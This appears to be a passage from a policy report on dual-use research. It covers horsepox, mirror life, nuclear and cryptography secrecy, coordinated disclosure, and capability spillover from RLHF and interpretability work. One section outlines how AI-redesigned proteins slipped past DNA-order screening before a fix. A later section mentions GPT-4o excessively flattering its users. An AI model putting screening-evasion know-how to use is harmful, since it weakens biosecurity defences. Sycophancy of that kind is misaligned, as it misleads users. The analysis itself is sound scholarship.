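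The synthesis of horsepox is the clearest example of work outside those policies. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid researchers at the University of Alberta to assemble the virus from synthetic DNA, hoping to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Tonix's chief executive was one of three authors on the resulting paper. Coyne (2018) notes in *Horsepox* that nobody had detected the virus in the wild since the mid-1980s. The fear was that someone could use the same approach to recreate smallpox, which now exists only in two secure laboratories.

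Esvelt objected, as described earlier, that specialists learned little from the work while everyone else learned where to look. The scientists who did the work described its significance much as the people who feared it did. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, call horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled and conclude that probably no virus is now beyond the reach of synthetic biology. *PLOS ONE* published the paper reporting the synthesis in January 2018, after its own committee on dual-use research had considered it. Another journal then invited opposing opinions from the scientists, the paper's academic editor and two critics. Tonix later developed a vaccine candidate based on horsepox, so the promised benefit was more than a pretext. As in the other cases, no misuse is publicly known.

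According to Epstein, the US policies on enhanced pathogens apply only to government-funded research, and extending them to privately funded research would take new regulations or a new law. In the three earlier cases, a public agency could at least have attached conditions to its money. With horsepox, the only funder that could ask whether the work was worth the risk was a company that expected to profit from it. A charitable foundation has no such commercial interest, but if it pays for similar work, it may also be the only funder that sees the plan.

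### Acting before the danger exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that it might spread widely because few natural enemies could attack it. Nobody could make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders make clear they would not pay for attempts. They saw no need to stop work on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

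Their article was an attention hazard, because it drew attention to a possible catastrophe that few people had considered. However, making a mirror bacterium would take years of work by a skilled and well-funded team, so the article was of very little use to a terrorist, but funders could act on it immediately. Its authors included Esvelt, who had criticised the horsepox paper, and Kate Adamala, who had stopped her own work towards mirror cells. Objecting was also much easier than in 2011, because nobody had a finished result to defend and a funder could turn down the work without suppressing anything.

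Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous, often by comparing the order with known sequences. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks different, though the protein may still do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published by Wittmann and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025, examined this existing weakness. The team, led from Microsoft, used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, and screening programs missed many of them. The team worked with the programs' developers on a fix before publishing. After the update, the programs caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

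The paper described the problem openly, while the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that vets people who ask for access. This was close to what the NSABB had wanted for H5N1, but here the authors and the journal decided before publication who would hold the data. It also helped that there was a fix to install. Much of the defence was in place before publication, so D in the earlier formula was short. Ferret-transmissible flu had no such fix, and managed access alone would not have provided one. The drawback of managed access is that outside scientists must apply before they can check the full result.

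### Whether the findings reached anyone dangerous

The best evidence that public information has drawn someone towards biological weapons is still Ayman al-Zawahiri's 1999 letter about how al-Qaeda came to notice them. The warnings that caught his attention had stressed how simply people could make such weapons, and he mentioned having read most of a book on the subject. This is a clear case of an attention hazard, because the public warnings gave him no method but directed him to these weapons and suggested that pursuing them would be easy. The letter is older than all four of the disputed papers, so it is evidence about the effect of publicity, not about whether anyone has used those papers.

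The only evidence about the risk from the papers themselves is that no misuse of them is known. By October 2026 the four findings had been public for a combined total of about 70 years. As a rough calculation, if each had a 1% chance a year of leading to an attack that investigators would notice and trace to it, the chance of seeing no such attack would be 0.99^70, or about 50%. At 5% a year it would be only 3%, while at 0.1% it would be 93%. The absence of known misuse is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year and almost no evidence against 0.1%. If an attack would kill ten million people, a risk of 0.1% a year still amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year for each finding.

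Even this assumes that misuse would be discovered. A state could use a paper in a secret programme, and a small group could try to follow one and fail without anybody noticing. The lack of known misuse so far also doesn't rule out misuse later, because a method that few people could carry out in 2001 may become easier as laboratory services get cheaper.

One explanation for this record, offered by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, is that published papers seldom contain enough information to repeat the work. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. At the J. Craig Venter Institute, where researchers built a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome, one step failed routinely for two years. The published article covered the problem in two sentences. Later, a researcher worked beside the institute's expert, using the same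 materials and trying to copy her movements, but got 20 successful results to her 2,000. Weapons programmes had trouble too. Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague.

There is good evidence that reading a paper is often not enough to repeat the work, but some of the evidence is weaker. The drug company Amgen could not reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. Perhaps the work required tacit skill, the kind people learn through practice, but some of the findings may simply have been wrong. The Soviet example is also mixed evidence, because the programme eventually succeeded. The need for tacit skill is a greater obstacle to an amateur than to a state that can hire experts and wait. Researchers have begun to test, in trials with novices, whether AI systems can now supply some of the missing skill.

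### A search through 52,713 preprints

It is hard to tell from the famous cases how common such findings are. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out using bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms matched 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. They then gave the newest 1,000 matches to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model.

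The model scored each paper three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria. Nine covered kinds of dual-use research, such as work that makes a disease more severe, and three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five themselves, to cover sensitive technical detail. They flagged the 232 of 1,000 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. Of these, 114 reached that threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a technical-detail criterion. Only 13 reached it in all three groups.

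The 23% figure applies only to papers that had already passed the keyword search, not to biology preprints in general. If the rest of the 2,361 papers resembled the 1,000 assessed, the model would flag about 550, or 1% of the whole collection. A flag means little by itself. A score of 3 requires only "moderate" evidence, and one of the pandemic criteria is simply that the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a vaccine study could easily qualify. Smith and Kamradt-Scott cite an NIH review that designated 10 projects as dual-use research of concern, at an agency with more than 50,000 projects. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NIH was applying a narrower policy to projects rather than papers, but they show how much the count depends on the definition.

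The researchers give no error rate, because nobody compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of human experts on a large scale. As a partial check, they used the model to score 500 biology papers that had failed the keyword search and 500 random papers from a server used mainly by other sciences. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.001, against 1.16 for the 1,000 screened papers. So the model can tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects, which is much easier than telling hazardous pathogen papers from harmless ones. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the screened papers, the average was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's.

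The researchers also measured how closely GPT-4.1's scores agreed across the three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, though one did so only after rounding up. Agreement was lowest on the criterion for ways of making or acquiring a dangerous agent, which a security reviewer would particularly care about. Even high agreement would not prove the scores right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

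Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim that the flagged papers are dangerous. They suggest that such tools could help committees decide which submissions experts should review first. That seems reasonable if the experts also check a sample of the papers the tool doesn't flag. They have no information on how many hazardous papers their keyword search missed, and they didn't examine full texts, which contain most of the methods.

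### Lewis and colleagues' argument, and the case for openness

Lewis and colleagues used the mousepox, H5N1 and botulinum cases to argue that decisions about sharing a finding should depend on who the likely attackers are, rather than on a general choice between openness and secrecy. Sharing an easily discovered finding may be fine if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably have it already. Publicising it can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, since most of them may be unable to discover it alone.

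Lewis and colleagues also compare the worst outcomes. For the botulinum toxin, this was a new terrorist weapon whose harm would be limited because toxins are hard to distribute widely. They think at least limited disclosure may have been better than secrecy. Withholding the sequence had also reduced the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin. For mousepox, the worst outcome was a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. They argue that publication needs a stronger justification when a catastrophe on that scale is possible, even if the stated purpose is to raise the alarm. When reviewers are unsure how dangerous something is, Lewis and colleagues usually favor more caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

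They advise making these judgements before the work starts. The worst time is during a public fight over a finished paper, because the fight draws attention to the finding and may reward researchers who want notoriety. They note that funders create part of the problem, since many require grantees to make their data public while also asking them to watch for misuse. A funder can resolve that conflict by specifying in the grant agreement who will decide what to do if a result turns out to be sensitive.

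The strongest statement of the opposing view came with the 1918 papers. Fauci and Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, argued that open publication would bring more scientists to the problem and speed up vaccines, drugs and surveillance. Their example was that H5N1 viruses then circulating in Asia already had five of the ten genetic changes that the new research associated with human-to-human spread in 1918, so scientists could watch for the others. They concluded that the "certain benefits" of such research far outweighed "any theoretical risks".

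That comparison is lopsided, because the benefits were also predictions. Fauci and Gerberding were hardly neutral either, since she ran CDC, which had rebuilt the virus, and he ran an institute within NIH, which had supported the research. The surveillance argument is still serious. Lewis and colleagues themselves suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in the H5N1 case, since withholding the mutations would have made a natural pandemic harder to anticipate. Flu can acquire dangerous mutations naturally, and laboratories in many countries monitor for them, so a short list of approved readers would probably have left some of those laboratories out.

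The case for openness is weaker for findings that no surveillance system would use. Nobody needed to watch for a natural version of the altered mousepox virus, and the main defensive value of that paper was the news that vaccination might fail. The scientists could have told smallpox drug developers this without a publicity campaign. A funder that hears the case for openness can therefore ask the applicant which laboratories would use the result and what they would do differently.

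## Secrecy in nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security

Most of the disputes in biology were about a single paper. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and computer security researchers tried to agree on rules for a whole field, so their experience is better evidence of when restraint can work. The physicists failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940, with many of the same people involved.

### Szilard's request in 1939

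Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that leading British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought his proposed chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the reactions he was then considering.

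In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, the result could be a self-sustaining chain reaction, which could perhaps power a bomb. He wanted to keep any such finding from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought caution meant preparing for the worst, while Fermi thought it meant playing down an unlikely danger.

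On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to try the same experiments. He explained the danger and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just decided to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

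Szilard and his friends still hoped to keep later results secret, especially the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

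Joliot's group refused for several reasons, which Weart pieced together from letters and interviews. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible, and they wanted to develop nuclear power, work for which they might lose funding if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. A news report had also given them the impression that Americans had already announced the discovery, though the American experiment concerned a different, harmless effect. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

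In a letter to Szilard that April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but insisted that it would work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the question. The French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was willing to wait. Joliot's group therefore probably underestimated how long the result would have stayed unpublished if it had agreed.

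After the refusal, the Columbia group published too. Szilard later blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had concluded that the secret was out because a physicist in Illinois knew their results, but Szilard had told that physicist himself and made him promise to keep quiet.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits this paper with starting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. German physicists would presumably have measured the number themselves before long, so the paper probably only brought their programme forward.

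### How journals began to hold papers back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He asked the *Physical Review* to hold it, and the editor agreed to wait for his permission to print it, according to a letter on American Institute of Physics notepaper (1940).

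Szilard also used the paper to pressure the government. He and Albert Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless officials wanted it withheld and were ready to act. This led to another meeting of the government's uranium committee, which had promised $6,000 for graphite the previous October but had not yet paid. Szilard's motives were good, but any funder might hesitate to reward this tactic, because doing so would give researchers a reason to produce results alarming enough to bargain with.

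The money arrived that spring. Fermi used the graphite to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would largely determine whether such a reactor could work. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department persuaded him to withhold it. The government had paid for the graphite but set no rules about publication. At a committee meeting in April, an admiral had only suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

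In May the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element (plutonium) that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, without seeing its connection with fission. A voluntary promise to withhold dangerous findings could not have stopped them, because they didn't know theirs was dangerous.

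The Berkeley paper caused protests from as far away as Britain and helped to settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors and proposed that his group see papers on fission before publication. The editors agreed, and within weeks the group, which had no government participation, was deciding which American papers on fission could appear.

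The war did much to change people's minds. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped that the request now came from a committee of the National Academy, and that someone other than the author judged each paper. To address the harm to careers, Breit promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. The editor of the *Physical Review* sent withheld papers for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024). Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established a reputation. A funder could adopt that idea directly.

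Silence can also reveal information. In 1940 the *Physical Review* reported an important discovery about uranium by two Soviet physicists, and Americans did not respond publicly. According to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States was working on a bomb.

### What the graphite secret achieved

A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Fermi's secret figure for absorption by the carbon in graphite was 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got 7.5, close to 7.8, the most a colleague had calculated a reactor could tolerate. Germany abandoned graphite for heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war by correcting Bothe's error.

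Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that German graphite really was unsuitable. They put the true figure for pure carbon at about 3.2 and think Fermi came so close largely because of errors in his experiment. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist reported the boron within months, and the army knew about it by February 1942. The army gave up on graphite anyway because it thought nobody could make a purer kind in practice. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania.

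If this is right, secrecy about the number probably made little difference to Germany. Bothe would have learned from publication that something was wrong with his sample, but his colleagues discovered that without Fermi's help and still had no better graphite. Still, a hint in 1940, before the army lost patience, might have led Germany to look harder for a purer source. The secret may also have mattered more elsewhere. Weart notes that Soviet scientists and the French physicists who escaped to Britain also neglected carbon, and their access to materials differed from Germany's.

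### The Adleman grant

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. For decades it had little competition from university researchers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, which most experts had thought impossible, according to the BBC's *Geeks v government*. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a practical system.

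Much of the money for such research came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that an NSF official agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review cryptography proposals. The official added that the NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

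In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. If they had, the NSA could have attached its own conditions to the money. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times* that August.

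The NSF kept its role. It approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, on condition that he report any results that might need to be classified and hold them back for up to 60 days while the NSF reviewed them. The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass any results it was unsure about to an agency that could. MIT thought the grant's wording unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF negotiated new wording and funded Rivest in September 1981.

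This was a sensible settlement, because the hazard affected the terms of the grant but not whether the research took place. The time limit also kept a review from becoming an indefinite ban. But the settlement relied on Adleman to recognise a dangerous result himself, which the Berkeley physicists had failed to do, and the agency that judged the danger had an interest in keeping other people's codes weak. The Christian Science Monitor complained that the mere possibility of classification was the problem, however rarely it happened.

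Meanwhile a study group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. This worked partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA understood the subject. The NSA still worried that a single major breakthrough could get past this review. It also started its own unclassified grant programme, but kept trying to influence the NSF. A cryptographer quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* writes that the NSA tried to block his NSF award in 1996, and that the programme manager refused and told him.

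Wallerstein noted in 1982 that American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication, and that too much secrecy about encryption could leave them open to fraud and sabotage. Public-key cryptography, which Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group developed, now protects online payments and lets a computer check that a software update really comes from its maker. Open publication helped make it secure because outsiders could attack the methods and find weaknesses before banks relied on them.

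The NSA did have reason to worry, though. Good encryption also protects foreign governments and criminals from eavesdropping, and the resulting loss to American intelligence is mostly secret. Corrigan-Gibbs concludes in *Keeping Secrets* that both sides' concerns proved prescient. The benefit to the public as a whole looks much larger than the loss, but an agency whose job was to read foreign messages would have weighed the research differently.

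### Coordinated disclosure and the time to patch

Computer security researchers usually delay publication rather than give it up. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software and sets a deadline for publication, often about 90 days away. The company uses that time to confirm the flaw and to write, test and release a patch. The researcher publishes the details when the patch is released or a little later.

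The deadline matters because a company might otherwise ignore the report. Repairs cost money, and customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher will often publish anyway, so that users can protect themselves without waiting for a fix. Publication also lets other experts check the patch and look for similar flaws.

This procedure assumes that someone can repair the flaw. The team that tested DNA-screening software, described earlier, could follow much the same steps because the software's developers could update it. If a flaw cannot be repaired, the deadline would only set when attackers learn about it. Flaws in AI models can be difficult to remove permanently, which makes the procedure harder to apply to them.

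A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the company repaired, so releasing the patch reveals part of the secret. Users then have to install it before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

AI systems may be shortening the time between the disclosure of a security flaw and its use by attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports 2026 figures from the security company Rapid7 on the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. SecureWorld's *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era* describes another 2026 report, on more than 11,000 flaws, that puts the gap between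 disclosure and attack at hours. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, a summary of security news, gives an average of about 8 hours, down from 53 days in 2024.

These figures measure different things, so it is unsurprising that they disagree. Rapid7's figures also depend on how quickly officials update the list. Security companies benefit from alarming numbers. A shorter delay also doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI. The trend is still believable, because AI systems can read a disclosure and write attack code much faster than most people can.

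Repairs seem to be getting slower. ThreatCluster cites a Verizon report in which the median time to fix flaws that attackers were already using rose to 43 days, while the share of organisations that fully patched them fell from 38% to 26%. The two medians describe different sets of flaws, but as a rough illustration, an organisation attacked after 5 days and patched after 43 is exposed for 38 days. This suggests that a researcher should measure D, the time until a defence is ready, up to the day when most users have installed the patch. Holding back the technical details for longer may help, but less so if AI can reconstruct them from the patch.

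### Why restraint worked better in some cases

| | Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Cryptography, around 1980 | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use the result | A few laboratories, and then only states | Governments and firms, later almost anyone with a computer | Many attackers, some with little skill |
| Repair after publication | None | Governments could replace their own weak codes, but slowly | Often a patch within weeks, if users install it |
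| State control of materials or money | Little at first, but extensive by 1942 | Much of the research money, but no scarce materials | Little of either |
| What happened | Secrecy failed in 1939 and held in the United States from mid-1940 | Publication continued, with limited review | A short delay, then publication |

Secrecy could fail even when few people could use a result. Very few laboratories could do Joliot's experiment in 1939, but the plan to withhold results needed all of them to agree, and one refusal ended it. By mid-1940 Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing, so American journals could prevent most of the remaining publication on their own. Software researchers are far too numerous and scattered for such an agreement. Coordinated disclosure avoids this problem because it requires only a few months of silence from each researcher, which most can accept.

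How long researchers withhold a finding should depend on how easily the problem can be fixed. A patch makes a software flaw much less useful to attackers, so its release is a natural time to publish. Nuclear physicists had no such date to wait for, because no fix could protect a city from an atomic bomb. They eventually published most of what they had withheld because the war was over and the bomb was no longer a secret.

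Controlling materials was probably more protective than secrecy. Germany had no suitable graphite, regardless of what its physicists knew. Cryptographers needed little more than mathematics and computers, so the NSA had no material to withhold. It also could not control their funding while the NSF was willing to pay.

A funder's refusal has the same limits. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent some radium, and he and a colleague detected the neutrons from fission in one afternoon. No foundation or government agency could have prevented this experiment by turning down a proposal. The first working reactor, in 1942, did depend on government support. The physicists wanted about 250 tons of very pure graphite, and they got it because the government put their order ahead of every other customer's.

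## Safety research that makes AI systems more capable

A result in AI safety could do harm even if everyone who uses it means well, whereas a dangerous result in biology or nuclear physics does harm mainly through weapons or laboratory accidents. If powerful AI is itself the danger, research that helps companies build it sooner leaves less time to prepare. For example, a better way of controlling an AI system may make the system easier to sell, and the sales help pay for the next one. Vaccine research doesn't have this problem, because a better vaccine doesn't make the next pandemic come sooner.

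### How a safety result could do harm

The argument that capability spillover, the boost that safety research can give to AI's power, does more harm than good in some cases has four premises:

1. Sufficiently powerful AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intends, unless people solve certain safety problems before it arrives.
2. If it arrives sooner, they will have solved fewer of those problems.
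3. Some safety results make it arrive sooner.
4. For some of these results, the safety work lost is worth more than the safety gained.

If all four premises are true, some safety research does more harm than good even when its users are honest and careful. Funders who pay for work on this danger have already accepted the first, though many other people reject it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the second premise. Researchers study safety using current AI systems, so if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation and get half as much safety work out of it. Fierce competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety, according to the paper. However, a single safety result is more likely to cause a one-off gain than a permanent doubling of speed. If it brings the next generation forward by a week, researchers lose a week with one generation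 rather than half their time with every generation.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose own work is the most disputed example, suggested weighing the two effects roughly like this:

N = S − X × A

N is the net value of the research, S is the progress on safety, A is how much sooner powerful AI arrives, and X is the exchange rate between S and A. Like T in the earlier formula, A should count only the time until somebody else would have produced the result.

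Suppose a project does as much for safety as four weeks of work by today's whole field, but brings powerful AI forward by one week. If the lost week is worth one week of today's work, X is 1 and the project gains three weeks overall. If the field grows steadily and will be five times as large when powerful AI arrives, the lost week is worth five of today's, so X is 5 and the project loses a week overall. But the field may instead grow because AI improves and more people start to worry, in which case the growth also comes a week sooner and X is again about 1. So whether the fourth premise holds depends on why the safety field grows, as well as on the project.

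People also disagree about what counts as capability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counts general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. By that definition, much safety research has no spillover. Making an image classifier harder to fool, for example, tends to make it less accurate on ordinary images. Christiano replied that unreliability and confident falsehoods keep companies from selling AI for many purposes, so research that fixes them makes AI more profitable. Hendrycks accepts that safer systems sell better but thinks this speeds up AI development very little compared with direct work on capabilities. By Christiano's broader definition, nearly all safety research that helps with current products has some spillover, so it is more useful to ask how much a project has than whether it has any.

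Managed access can keep a pathogen's sequence from terrorists, but vetting users doesn't stop safety research from making AI more capable, because the companies most likely to apply a safety result are also the ones building the powerful systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. An assessment limited to misuse would miss the separate danger that the technique makes AI systems more capable.

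### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer helpful, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. They published the method in 2017. A team under Geoffrey Irving adapted it to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team, and a follow-up paper brought the method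 close to what a product would need. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products, and he left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

Christiano had worked on RLHF to prepare for more ambitious safety methods that need many of the same components, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen where they fail. He also thought RLHF had contributed little to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method by the time it mattered commercially.

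His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seemed, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in a rush once they noticed, making progress more abrupt.

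Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT conversational and easy for anyone to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He expected that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF. Habryka replied that OpenAI had surely used such examples too, and that they worked less well.

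Habryka's and Christiano's estimates are closer than their argument suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion is 2% to 5% of the total, or one to three weeks of that year's spending. If progress were proportional to spending, Habryka's estimate would amount to a gain of one to three weeks, compared with the few days Christiano claimed. Extra money probably buys less than proportional progress, which would narrow the gap, but a race between companies can continue for years, which would widen it.

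Habryka also complained that people had told him both that RLHF work was making a real difference and that somebody else would soon have done it. The objection is fair because a defender has to assume the same rediscovery time, T, when estimating both the benefit and the harm. Christiano held that RLHF was certain to come eventually and was still worth doing, which is consistent if an early start let safety researchers learn things they could not have learned as well in a hurry.

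Christiano noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting much attention. This supports his view that OpenAI's decision to launch a free public product mattered more than the training method. The method may still have mattered, because a less helpful assistant might have attracted fewer users.

Coefficient Giving, a safety funder, did have some influence here, because it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. But a condition against RLHF would hardly have stopped OpenAI from building larger models. Christiano thinks people concerned about safety sped up AI much more by deliberately helping to train GPT-3 than by any side effect of safety research. If he is right, a funder's decision to support an organisation trying to build powerful AI matters more than its decision to support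 a particular safety project there.

### Interpretability and two new designs

RLHF spread because it made products better. Interpretability could speed up AI more directly, because engineers who understand how a model works may be able to design a better one.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. The discovery helped explain how models pick up patterns from their input. That December, other researchers published H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a new design for language models. Most language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to compare each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation in that step. H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which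 carries forward a running summary of the text, so doubling the length only about doubles the computation.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traced the connection through the influences that the papers themselves acknowledged. The H3 researchers wrote that the induction-heads paper inspired their sketch of how a small attention model solves a recall task, in which it must remember which items went together. The paper on Hyena, a later design built on H3, said the work would not have been possible without research on how transformers work internally, and cited the induction-heads paper among others.

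The post said these two papers "will probably not shorten AI timelines much", because such a design seemed unlikely to become the state of the art, but it still cited them as evidence that understanding AI systems better leads to more capable ones. Mamba, a design published in late 2023, reuses part of H3, and companies including IBM and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability research deserves only part of the credit for H3's influence, because work on state space models began before anyone had described induction heads.

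In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford sees many more such cases. He credits induction heads with improving several state space models, and describes how two researchers in 2013 used a new way of explaining a model's decisions to find a record-setting image classifier. Potts was defending interpretability against people who call it useless, so he had reason to count generously, and he includes informal analysis that others would call ordinary engineering. The 2013 example also predates most organised AI safety research, so it shows that interpretability can improve AI models, but not that safety funding has done so.

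Potts found no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining the model's internal workings. Commenters on the H3 post did point to methods for controlling models that came out of interpretability, such as adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, which can shift its behaviour predictably. Such methods are promising, but the record so far weakens the case for funding interpretability solely for safety.

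### Whether to publish interpretability research

The H3 paper worried enough people that in 2023 two safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, wrote criteria for publishing interpretability work. They described three ways such work could improve capabilities. A finding might directly suggest a better model, it might inspire someone else's design, as happened with H3, or interpretability tools might help engineers test changes faster.

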